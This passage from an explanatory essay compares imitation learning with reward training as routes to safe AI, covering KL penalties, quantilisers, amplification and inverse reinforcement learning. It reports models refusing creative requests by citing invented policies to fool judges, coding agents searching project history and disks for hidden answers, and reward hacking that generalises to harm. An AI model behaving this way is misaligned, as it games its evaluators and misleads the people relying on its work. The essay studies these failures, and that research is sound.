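| Quantiliser with q = 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| KL budget of 6.9 nats | 0.37 |
| KL budget of 10 nats | 0.52 |
| KL budget of 20 nats | 0.97 |

The quantiliser's KL divergence from the imitator can be up to log(1,000), or 6.9 nats. It is still safer than an agent with a KL budget of that size, because its limit applies to every action separately, whereas the agent can use its whole budget to make one action more likely. To keep the probability of the disaster below one in a million, a KL budget would have to be about 0.000006 nats, which would let the assistant raise the library's probability from 30% to only about 30.2%.

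These figures are worst cases, and they apply only if the disaster earns a high enough reward. With a fixed β and rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy can't make anything more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was under the imitator. That factor is 148 if β is 0.2, but 485 million if β is 0.05, so a weak penalty offers little protection. Rewards add up over a long task, which raises the limit further.

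### Where each limit breaks down

In the earlier example, an agent that took the highest-scoring of a million plans got a strange, harmful one about three times in four. Only about four of the top thousand plans are strange, so a quantiliser with q = 0.001 would pick a strange one about four times in a thousand. This is much better than its guarantee, which sets no limit here because one in a thousand of all the plans is strange.

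MIRI warns that quantilisers behave poorly when they make repeated choices. If the assistant quantilises three emails separately with q = 0.001, a particular sequence of three can become a billion times as likely, so quantilising no longer protects against a one-in-a-billion disaster. Quantilising the whole correspondence as a single plan avoids this, but the assistant then has to predict everyone's replies.

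The guarantee also concerns only losses. *When to use quantilization* divides an action's true value into the reward designers specified and a hidden part they left out. If the hidden part can only be a loss, and averages £50 under the director's habits, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 loses at most £500 on average. But her habits may also do hidden good that makes up for some of the harm, such as keeping the caretaker friendly. Selecting for low prices could remove the good and leave the harm. If hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

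A KL penalty has a further weakness when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger. Kwa and colleagues proved that an agent can then get an arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence from the base policy, while being no more useful. Suppose that, under the imitator, the chance of a response being overrated by more than t points is 1/t². An agent that gives such responses with probability 10/t gains at least 10 points on average. The divergence is about 0.01 nats at t = 10,000, where the agent gives one such response in 1,000, and about 0.00015 nats at t = 1,000,000, where it gives one in 100,000.

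Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. Putting the highest-scoring text they could find into 1% of responses would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. A reward with a maximum, such as 1 for a passed test, rules out this failure but doesn't change the calculation for the one-in-a-billion disaster.

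### An imitator that cannot rule things out

Safety depends on the agent's distance from the director, but so far we have measured its distance from the imitator. Imitation training makes KL(director ‖ imitator) small, so the imitator gives a fair probability to whatever she does. Reward training limits KL(agent ‖ imitator). Suppose she never pays a deposit without checking, but the imitator does so 0.5% of the time. KL(director ‖ imitator) can then be as low as about 0.005 nats. If an agent copies the imitator exactly, KL(agent ‖ imitator) is zero, but KL(agent ‖ director) is infinite because the agent sometimes does something she never does.

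Cohen and colleagues argue that a careful imitator will leave many openings of this kind. In an unfamiliar situation, it doesn't know what the demonstrator would do, so it should give some probability to many actions, including some she would never take. If we sample from the imitator directly, most of these actions will hardly ever occur, but reward training selects the ones that get high reward.

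Theorem 1 of their paper makes this precise for an imitator that weights every computable policy by the Solomonoff prior, halving the weight for each extra bit. Let E be an event that has never happened before, such as the first message from a new bank. Let U be the agent's utility function, which might simply add up its rewards, and let v be a target just below the best utility it could achieve. Once E happens, there is a policy that does better than v and diverges from the imitator by less than

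Δ ln 2 nats, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, ξ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a constant for the code that searches for a good policy. (The printed theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which makes the bound looser.)

The proof pairs each policy on the imitator's list with a modified version. The modified policy behaves the same way until E happens, then searches for a way to beat v and carries it out. The instructions for this switch add at most Δ bits, so the modified policy starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. The two make the same predictions until E happens, so evidence before then can't change that ratio. When E happens, at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight belongs to policies that now seek reward, so the imitator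 must give any course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeker gives it. Taking the logarithm gives the bound.

This complicates Cohen and Hutter's argument that an imitator will give little weight to a model in which the director plans perfectly in only a few situations, though the theorem is consistent with it. If the switch to such a model takes 1,000 bits to describe, the model's weight could be as low as 2^(−1000), and an imitator sampling its own predictions would never act on it. But an agent trained on reward can make the switch while diverging from the imitator by at most 693 nats, however long it then runs. That is a large divergence for one email, but over a million words it averages less than 0.001 nats per word. The agent can also imitate faithfully until something new happens, leaving all of its permitted divergence available for the switch.

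Seeing more of the demonstrator's actions changes the bound surprisingly little. It matters only because common events stop being new and the remaining ones take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new event in a person's last month with the simplest in their second month of life. They prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. One reason is that reaching a certain time step is itself a new event, and some enormous numbers have short descriptions. For example, time step 10^(10^100) takes only a few symbols to write, and no feasible amount of data will reach it.

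The theorem assumes an idealised learner that no computer could run, and nobody knows how large Δ would be for a real assistant. It also shows only that a low-penalty reward-seeking policy exists, not that training will find one.

### The teacher who said nothing

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model, played the student and was also the teacher's base policy. Another model rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

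An ordinary per-token penalty was hard to tune because it either kept the agent from learning much or became negligible once the agent found a high-reward strategy. The researchers therefore built the agent so that its divergence over a whole conversation could not exceed a fixed limit. They trained three agents with a limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

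The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and short turns leave room for more turns. With a limit of 20 nats, an agent could use most of it in the first few turns to establish mutual silence, and staying silent after that used very little more. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent used nearly all of it on the same strategy and succeeded only part of the time.

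GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model v. 10-nat agent | 84.7% v. 15.3% | 71.0% v. 29.0% |
| Base model v. 20-nat agent | 88.7% v. 11.3% | 96.0% v. 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent v. 20-nat agent | 82.3% v. 17.7% | 85.7% v. 14.3% |

An agent with a budget of 10 nats can always behave in a way that its base policy would in only one of every e¹⁰, or about 22,000, conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations from which the training data was drawn has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the base policy but moved more than 10 nats away from the people the base policy imitates.

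When the researchers doubled the length of the conversations but kept the total divergence budget the same, empty responses were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A low divergence per token is therefore little reassurance in a long task, because the divergence comes mostly from the agent's initial switch to the new behavior.

Silence is a harmless failure, and the experiment supports only part of the theory. Reward training did steer the model into a simple pattern that people would rarely produce. Under the theorem, such patterns are simple because they are the best way to earn reward, but this one was simple for another reason. Cohen and colleagues consider both the model and the training too weak to show the full effect.

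### Anchoring to an imitator that asks

They propose measuring the agent's divergence from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator, which asks the demonstrator what to do when its leading models of her make different predictions. If her true policy is among those models, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than she does, so an agent's divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from her. Limiting the agent's divergence from the imitator therefore also limits its divergence from her. If she would never pay a deposit without checking, an agent with a finite limit can't either.

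The agent must also be free to ask instead of acting. In the booking example with three candidate policies, the lowest probabilities added up to 0.6. An agent that always acted would diverge from them by at least 0.51 nats at each such choice, so 20 choices would use up a budget of 10 nats.

The remedy is untested because nobody knows how to approximate this imitator at the scale of a language model. Developers could train several models and use the lowest probability any of them gives. But Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless developers have strong reason to think the models cover every serious hypothesis about the demonstrator. They also expect the constraint to somewhat reduce the system's ability, and at best they offer a route to "decently-superhuman performance".

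Even a perfect version would still have a loose KL budget. If the director has a one-in-a-billion chance of being fooled by the fraudster, the agent could raise that to one half within a budget of 10 nats. The remedy works best for things she would never do at all. A quantiliser built on the same imitator would have a tighter limit but face the same practical problem.

### How closely developers still hold to the imitator

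Cohen and colleagues describe all leading language models as reward-trained agents with a KL penalty. Many published recipes for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, no longer fit that description. *DAPO* (2025) drops the penalty on the grounds that such models move far from their starting point anyway. It also replaces the learned reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists several other projects that dropped the penalty, and two that kept it and still reported large gains. In one comparison, the penalty held the model so close to its starting point that its score on a mathematics test levelled off.

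*Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps a penalty but periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the agent. If training reached the best policy each time, each round would multiply the imitator's original probabilities by another factor of e^(R/β). Ten rounds with the same rewards would weaken the penalty as much as dividing β by ten.

Most of these methods still limit how far a policy moves in each update. *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a forum discussion, suggests this limit may help explain why language models seem less prone than older game-playing agents to bizarre solutions. But repeated updates can still move the policy far. If each update can raise a response's probability by 20%, about 110 updates can take it from one in a billion to one half. A commenter there also doubts that even a true KL penalty constrains a model's long-term plans, because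 it mostly keeps the sentences natural, and natural sentences can lead up to cheating.

Published figures on the amount of reward training vary widely. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the computing used for Olmo 3, an open family of models. The larger reasoning model used about 1.12 million GPU-hours (hours on one AI chip) before its reward and preference training began, and 97,000 during it, or 8% of the total. For the version without long reasoning, the corresponding stages took 0.6%. These figures leave out experiments and failed runs, which accounted for over 90% of the computing used for reinforcement learning.

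*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports spending $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a company blog, says the coding firm Cursor disclosed that its model Composer 1.5 used more computing for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. If that is right, the imitation stage was the smaller part of the work. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* says there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales. The amount of computing is also a rough guide to safety, because a short run with a badly chosen reward can do more damage than a long run with a good one.

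### What reward training has taught models to do

Reward hacking is earning a high reward by exploiting flaws in how it is measured, without doing the intended task. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied it in tasks such as creative writing, where no rule can check the answer. They treated one large model as the gold standard, trained smaller models to judge as it did, and used those judges to reward other models. When the judges gave scores without reasoning first, the models they rewarded earned higher and higher scores from them, while the gold-standard judge rated those models' responses lower and lower.

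With judges that reasoned, the gold-standard scores also rose, because a small Llama model learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and declare its refusal appropriate. This fooled both the gold-standard judge and GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, where the model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time in creative writing. Liu and colleagues trained without a KL penalty by default because adding one had not improved performance. Refusing every story by citing an invented policy is very different from what any human writer does, even though each sentence of the refusal reads normally.

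Coding agents are rewarded for passing tests, which are less open to flattery than human raters but can still leak the answer. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading models new problems in an environment with the answer removed. Nearly all of them still searched for it. They looked through the project's history for the official fix, inspected the version-control system's stored files, and scanned the disk for newer code or hidden tests. They did this mostly on the hardest problems, and some models went much further than others. Gui thinks they learned the habit in training environments where the answer could be found.

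Such habits can spread. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which models trained on harmless reward hacks began to hack in new ways and sometimes behaved harmfully in unrelated ways, much as models trained on insecure code did. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) used simple grid worlds designed for safety tests and found that further reinforcement learning did not correct the problem. The study attributes the problem to capable models optimising a proxy rather than to any particular training choice.

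On 6 December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat during complex tasks. This suggests that developers can reduce reward hacking, but it doesn't establish that closeness to human behaviour caused the reduction.

Starting from an imitator still gives some protection that the worst-case bounds leave out. A model can only be rewarded for responses it produces, and a training run that generates ten million responses has about a 1% chance of producing a one-in-a-billion response even once. Bizarre plans may therefore never be rewarded, unless training reaches them through a series of smaller steps that are each rewarded. By contrast, programmers search a project's history every day, so an imitator of programmers will try it early. Similarly, if developers rewarded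 the director's assistant for low prices, it would be unlikely to stumble on a plan to take over the church hall, but it could easily learn to exaggerate the food bank's troubles to get a discount, because people do that too.

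## Whether imitation can go beyond human ability

Reward training lets the director's assistant do better than she would by acting differently from her. Some researchers would rather keep imitation and have a system do work no single person could do, using only steps that a person might take. They disagree about how capable such a system could become, and about whether a sufficiently capable one would still be imitating people.

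### Speed, copies and selection

If an imitator works 100 times as fast as the director, it can do nearly two years of her work in a week. Developers can also run many copies at once. A thousand copies could write to a thousand possible donors in an afternoon, but they would save little time on a task where each step depends on the one before.

An imitator can achieve more if it makes many attempts and something can pick out the best one. Suppose an imitator of mathematicians has a one-in-a-thousand chance of proving a theorem each time it tries, and a program can check its proofs. A thousand attempts will produce a proof 63% of the time, and 10,000 attempts almost always will. A mathematician might have written any one of these attempts, but no mathematician has time to write 10,000.

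Choosing the best of 10,000 attempts is a search, so it is no longer pure imitation. The search is fairly harmless in mathematics, because a good proof checker hardly ever passes a wrong proof. The director has no such checker for her budgets, so the same search would favor budgets that were mistakenly rated too high.

### Two rounds of amplification

Christiano proposed iterated amplification, a way to combine copies of a model without searching for outcomes. A person answers questions with the help of many copies. Developers train a new model to imitate the whole group, and the person then works with copies of the new model.

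Suppose the director has to decide whether to open a second food bank across the river. Developers first train a model, A₀, to answer questions as she would after an hour's thought. An hour isn't long enough for this question, so in the first round she gets an hour and ten copies of A₀ to help her. She asks one copy what the rent would be, another how many families live too far away to walk, another whether the volunteers would travel, and so on. Then she combines the ten answers into a recommendation. She does the same with many other questions, and the developers train a new model, A₁, to give the group's final answers directly.

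In the second round, she returns to the decision with ten copies of A₁. When she asks whether the volunteers would travel, A₁ gives the answer she would have reached by asking ten copies of A₀ about bus times, shifts and last winter's rota. The first round was equivalent to 11 hours of her thinking, the second is equivalent to 1 + 10 × 11 = 111 hours, and six rounds would be equivalent to more than a million. No one rewards a model at any stage for how the second food bank turns out.

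Each round of training adds mistakes, however, and later rounds build on them. Suppose each new model gets 1% of its answers wrong for reasons of its own, and any wrong answer that the director misses spoils her conclusion. The table shows how often each model would then be wrong:

| Model | Hours of thinking it stands for | Wrong answers if she catches no mistakes | Wrong answers if she corrects nine in ten |
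|---|---|---|---|
| A₀ | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| A₁ | 11 | 10.5% | 2.0% |
| A₂ | 111 | 67% | 2.9% |

With ten questions per session, the error rate levels off after a few rounds if she corrects more than nine in ten errors. If she corrects fewer, it grows faster and faster until most answers are wrong. She could ask several copies the same question and take the majority answer, but this removes only random errors, not the systematic ones that all copies of a model share.

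Some of those blind spots come from knowledge that never gets written down. After years of talking to people at the counter, the director may sense that many families won't queue on the high street, where their neighbours could see them. If she asks a copy which empty shop has the lowest rent, it may recommend one on the high street. The copy might know as much about those families as she does, but nothing in the question indicates that they matter here. She could explain, but people can't write down everything they know and often don't realise which parts are relevant.

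A person who spent 111 hours on the decision would also visit the shops, and what she learned there would change what she asked next. No one-hour session contains that kind of learning, so the models can't pick it up from the sessions. Amplification therefore works only to the extent that long pieces of thinking can be divided into short ones that make sense on their own.

### Predicting people in unusual situations

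Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, propose a way to get the results of a long piece of thinking without splitting it into parts. They treat a language model as a predictor of whatever text might end up in its training data. Developers condition the model by giving it a prompt, which serves as evidence that certain text exists. The model then has to infer what sort of world would contain that text and what would come next. For example, developers could condition on a researcher starting a project and ask for the results a year later. To predict them, the model has to work out roughly what the researcher would do during that year.

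The director could ask in the same way for the final report of a team that spent five years studying hunger in the town, although no such team has existed. Hubinger and colleagues consider this approach the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of language models. The approach relies on the model not choosing early words to make later ones easier to predict.

Developers can condition a model only on observations, not on the facts behind them, so the model may infer a different explanation for a prompt than they intended. Given a prompt in which Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to be near his family. A model with information that he grew up in the Bay Area might instead infer that there had been an earthquake.

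The most dangerous unintended explanation is that another AI wrote the text. Suppose the model predicts that AI systems will write a tenth of such reports by 2031. The prompt describes a report so good that half of those systems could have written it, but only one human team in 10,000. The model should then assign a 99.8% probability to the author being an AI, and it will predict what that AI would write, including anything meant to mislead the reader. Developers can ask for work from before such systems existed, or for something less impressive, but either choice limits how far the model's output can exceed human ability.

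### Byrnes's dilemma

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, argues that imitation will never produce artificial superintelligence (ASI), and that ASI will be ruthless unless someone makes a theoretical breakthrough first. Byrnes uses "ruthless" to mean willing to lie, cheat and steal whenever it helps, and indifferent to whether anyone lives or dies.

An AI that acted at random would almost never achieve impressive feats such as building up innovative companies over many years or inventing new scientific paradigms, so an AI that achieves them must have some other way of finding the right actions. Byrnes sees only two ways that work in practice. One is to want certain outcomes and search for actions that bring them about, which Byrnes calls consequentialism. The other is to imitate skilled people.

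An imitator isn't ruthless by default, because most of the people it imitates aren't. But an AI that searches for ways to reach an outcome uses any means available. It can turn the idea that people should be happy into a plan to drug them, and the idea that lying is bad into a rule against getting caught lying. People also search for ways to reach outcomes, but Byrnes thinks evolution gave them social instincts that keep them from being ruthless, and that nobody yet knows how to build an equivalent into an AI.

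Byrnes sees two possibilities. If language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, they will never get far beyond what people have already worked out, and someone will eventually reach superintelligence by another route that relies on search. Otherwise, someone will get language models to superintelligence by making them search for outcomes. Byrnes expects the first but thinks the danger is the same in both cases.

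In the discussion below the essay, Byrnes describes a test of what "far beyond" means. Millions of language models would be sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, then checked for the kind of progress humanity has made since the Stone Age. The models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, Byrnes thinks their errors would build up until the whole system failed, much as errors do when the director misses too many of her helpers' mistakes. If they kept what worked, they would be selecting for outcomes, and over the centuries this would outweigh what they had learned from people.

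A commenter replied that people in the box would also keep what worked, without becoming ruthless. A good enough imitator might acquire something like their social instincts and keep them as it learned. Another reader doubted that imitation and consequentialism are the only options, since people learn a lot from being surprised. Byrnes's argument shows that long-term progress needs some test of new ideas beyond resemblance to old ones. It doesn't show that every such test would gradually erase what a model had learned from people, since that depends on what the test rewards.

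### Whether a frozen model can imitate years of learning

A month later, Byrnes (2026) defended a narrower claim in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. A learning algorithm such as AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, has one procedure for choosing the next move and another for permanently changing its parameters. It gets better the longer it runs, and Byrnes thinks people learn in broadly the same way. A language model's parameters usually stay fixed after training, so to imitate someone through a year of learning, the model would have to reproduce the effect of all the changes in her brain using only its context window, the text it can take into account at one time.

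Byrnes gives the example of a model trained on diaries that 1,000 people kept while they spent a month learning category theory, a branch of mathematics. The model would learn category theory and the mistakes that beginners make, so it could imitate a person before or after the month. But Byrnes doubts that it would learn how people make sense of a new subject well enough to imitate someone studying a subject that isn't in its training data.

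Developers could train a model on a full record of AlphaZero's progress from beginner to grandmaster. Byrnes is confident that the model could not then continue to superhuman strength with its parameters fixed. Developers could add code that updates the parameters as the model plays, but the further improvement would come from that code, not from imitation. Byrnes grants that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could reach superhuman strength with fixed parameters.

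A thought experiment illustrates the difficulty. A language model is trained on text from which all linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, has been removed, along with everything that depends on it. The model is then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context window and asked questions that go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that it would fail. The ideas in the subject build on one another, so nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication, and the model has a fixed number of layers in which to make sense of all this before it writes each token. A student would spend weeks on the textbooks, and her brain would change as she learned, so a page that meant nothing to her in the first week would make sense in the fourth.

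The obvious reply is that the model can take notes, because each token a reasoning model writes becomes input for the next step. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens performs a million layers of computation in sequence. It could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation suited to itself, and build on it later. Reward training could teach it to try another explanation when one isn't helping.

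Byrnes answers that the notes only add more textbook material. The textbooks already contain good explanations, and the model has to make sense of its own notes from scratch each time it writes a token. Even if the student could send her notes back a month, her earlier self would still need weeks to understand them. Between steps, the result of the last layer also gets back to the first layer only through the choice of a token, which carries about 17 bits if there are 130,000 tokens to choose from.

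Other replies accept much of this but draw narrower conclusions. One commenter argued that the obstacle is the design of current networks, and that imitation might work in one that carries a richer memory from one step to the next. Researchers have trained networks that turn a document directly into changes to a language model's parameters, although Byrnes doubts that this is the kind of learning people do. Another commenter thought AI systems could automate most AI research without that kind of learning, because the field already has the concepts it needs.

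Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. Byrnes points out that companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and that models struggle with unusual private software whose many parts depend on one another. Both facts fit the prediction, but they would also be true if models did learn from their context, but inefficiently. Byrnes accepts that a language model could in principle do any computation by writing out the steps, so the dispute is about whether it can do so efficiently enough to matter.

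### Imitation as slow uploading

Wyeth's proposal in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* requires an imitator that keeps learning. Suppose someone could scan the director's brain and run it as a program. The copy would probably still care about her and the food bank, even if it thought much faster than she did. Wyeth takes this as proof that a more capable agent can share a less capable one's goals, and suspects there is hardly any other way to achieve this, because an assistant that understood her well enough to serve her in every situation would need a model of her so detailed that it amounted to a copy.

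Since nobody can scan a brain in that much detail, Wyeth would build the copy gradually, by imitation. Developers would record the director's brain activity along with her actions, which would make the actions much easier to predict. If the recordings were too recent, the learner could read a choice she had already made from them, so the developers would supply older and older signals during training. They would also train the copy from scratch instead of fine-tuning a large language model, so a failed copy would be unlikely to start out much smarter than the director. Once the copy worked, faster computers would let it do more.

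Wyeth sees serious obstacles. If the director's next email depends on a phone call that the recordings don't include, the learner has to predict the caller as well as the director, so training would need a very carefully controlled environment. A copy could drift from the original over time, or go mad if it ran 10,000 times faster than everyone around it. It would also be much less capable than a large language model trained on rewards with the same computing power. A commenter added that a faithful copy of an amoral person would be amoral too. In reply, Wyeth suggested copying many people, so that the copies could enforce norms on one another as people do now.

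Byrnes objected that the plan relies on Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitation is probably safe, but that argument covers only imitation. An imitator that never learns anything new is too limited for the plan, and if developers add continual learning, the system is no longer purely an imitator. For example, a program that learns Pac-Man from people who are always kind to the ghosts will soon stop being kind if it then keeps learning from the score.

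Wyeth replied that developers would train the system only to imitate, with no separate objective for the added learning. They would use better methods that stay accurate over longer periods. The copy would learn as people do, because it imitates them. Byrnes then asked why, if that were possible, anyone would need a more elaborate plan than running a million copies of one person at 100 times normal speed. Wyeth answered that the copies might not stay faithful for 1,000 years of subjective time, and that nobody knows what "faithful" would mean, since no one has lived that long.

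The reply answers Byrnes's objection in principle, because a system that learned exactly as the director does would stay as safe as she is. But such a system would be hard to train. Ten years of recordings contain many examples of how she writes an email, but only one of how she changes over ten years. Cohen and Hutter's argument also relies on how people have behaved, and there are no records of how anyone behaves after several centuries of thought.

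### The mathematical results of 2026

Since Byrnes set out the dilemma in February, language models have gone well beyond known mathematics. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had refuted, in three or more dimensions, the Jacobian conjecture about when certain algebraic maps can be reversed. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), noted that the counterexample is very quick to check but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids move. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), this took about 10,000 agents and millions of dollars.

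In October, OpenAI published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. Only 21% are counterexamples, so most of the results needed a general argument, not just the right example. Later that month, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced proofs of the local smoothing and Kakeya conjectures, two central problems in analysis. It also announced that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long some logic problems take to solve, is false. OpenAI called the manuscripts "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

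So a system that starts out by imitating people can produce work that the experts it learned from could not. Which half of the dilemma this affects depends on how the system was trained. OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* describes the May model as a general-purpose reasoning model, neither trained specifically for mathematics nor set up to search through proof strategies. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports the computing used for the October results but not the training behind them. Reasoning models are normally trained both to predict text and to earn rewards, so the proofs probably came from a combination of imitation and search for outcomes. We can't tell from the proofs how much each contributed.

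Byrnes attributes language models' abilities almost entirely to the imitation stage, and cites several 2025 papers that play down the role of rewards. In one, Yue and colleagues found that reward-trained models did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more problems with enough attempts. If the same is true of the 2026 models, imitation combined with selection has gone further than the first half of the dilemma seems to allow. If the rewards made the difference, the 2026 models' results illustrate the second half, in which developers get language models past human data by making them search for outcomes.

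Byrnes could still answer that a proof is one step beyond human knowledge, while the sealed box requires a great many. The evidence from May supports this. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the model applied existing tools in a new area. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said it did not invent "something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thought people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. The October results may contain newer ideas, but each took the equivalent of only about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, so they don't test whether a model can do what people do over years of study.

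The proofs also don't test the claim about ruthlessness. A model that searches hard for a proof can do little harm if only a valid proof counts as success, and Byrnes has no objection to ruthless programs that play chess or design chips. Reward hacking is better evidence about ruthlessness, because it shows what models do when they can succeed without doing the task. The director would face that problem if she asked such a system whether to open the second food bank, because she would have to judge the answer herself.

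## Inferring what a user is trying to do now

The director may be unable to judge a machine's plan for a second food bank, but she can usually tell whether an assistant has understood what she wants this week. A narrow value learner tries to infer these short-term wants from what she does, then finds its own way to satisfy them.

### From two emails to a goal

Inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour, has to assume something about how people choose. If it assumed that the director always picks the best option, a single slip would rule out her real goal, so most methods assume only that she picks better options more often. In the maximum-entropy form, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, the probability of a trajectory τ (a sequence of states and actions) is

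P(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ))

where R(τ) is the total reward along the way. A trajectory worth one point more is e times as likely, or about 2.7 times.

This simple form suits a world without chance events. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers the version for worlds where actions have uncertain results. There, a person in state s takes action a with probability

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where V(s) = log ∑ exp(Q(s, a))

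The sum runs over the available actions, and Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the expected V of the next state. The name comes from another way to derive the formula, in which the learner describes outcomes by features, such as price and step-free access, and looks for the most random policy whose average features match the person's. If 90% of the director's bookings have step-free access but only 60% of the model's do, training raises the reward for step-free access.

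Suppose the assistant watches the director book a room for the spring meeting. It starts by considering three equally likely goals she might have: saving money, finding a room that the trustee in the wheelchair can enter easily, and staying on good terms with the caretaker. Her first email goes to the library instead of the church hall. The library offers her a free room up three steps or a £30 room with level access, and her second email accepts the £30 room. The table uses made-up scores to show how much better each email served each goal than the alternative did. With two options and a difference of d, the formula gives the email she sent a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

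| Possible goal | Email 1: difference | Probability | Email 2: difference | Probability | Belief after email 1 | Belief after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save money | 2 | 0.88 | −2 | 0.12 | 51% | 12% |
| Easy access | 1 | 0.73 | 3 | 0.95 | 42% | 81% |
| Please the caretaker | −2 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.50 | 7% | 7% |

Bayes' rule multiplies each goal's probability by the probability that the director would send the email if she had that goal, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The first email slightly favours saving money, but someone who only wanted to save money would be unlikely to send the second. The assistant can now suggest a café that has a level entrance, even if the director has never been there. How confident it should be depends on how consistently it thinks she chooses. Halving all the differences in the table lowers the final probability of access to 61%, and doubling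 them raises it to 97%.

The formula treats mistakes as random, but many human mistakes follow a pattern. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a mistake someone keeps repeating leads this kind of inference to wrong conclusions. The director tends to forget about access until the day before. If she took the free room up the steps for five meetings in a row for that reason, the formula would multiply the odds that she cared about money and not access by about two million.

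### Copying an action or serving its purpose

Suppose the director asks the caretaker for the church hall by sending a short standard note half the time and a chatty letter about people they both know the other half. Either one gets her the hall 90% of the time. The assistant can write the note perfectly, but it knows too little about those people, so its letters sound odd and work only 20% of the time. A clone of the director would still send each message half the time, and would get the hall 55% of the time. An assistant that has inferred that both messages are meant to get the hall can always send the note, and gets the hall 90% of the time.

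Christiano gave a starker example in an essay preserved as Arbital's *Against mimicry*. A person stacks some blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. By many measures of similarity, the robot's best imitation is to knock them over every time. Its KL divergence from the person is then log(1/0.05), or about 3 nats. If it ever stacks the blocks slowly, the divergence is infinite, because the person never does that. The logarithmic loss used in cloning doesn't reward slow successes either, since they never appear in the recordings. A robot that inferred the person's goal would stack the blocks slowly.

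This gap between demonstrator and imitator may be small for office emails, but it is unavoidable in iterated amplification, because each new model has to imitate a group more capable than itself. Christiano thought the sensible response was to fall back on maximising either the outcome the person seems to want or a rater's score for how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. Both options bring back the search for high scores, which tends to select errors and which an imitator avoids.

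### What behaviour cannot settle

To do better than the director, the assistant has to decide which of her actions were mistakes. Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, another of Christiano's essays, points out that even a perfectly accurate model of her behaviour would only let a machine copy her. Any improvement has to come from the part of the model that describes her errors. Christiano thought nobody knew how to extract a person's goals even from a table of what they would do in every situation.

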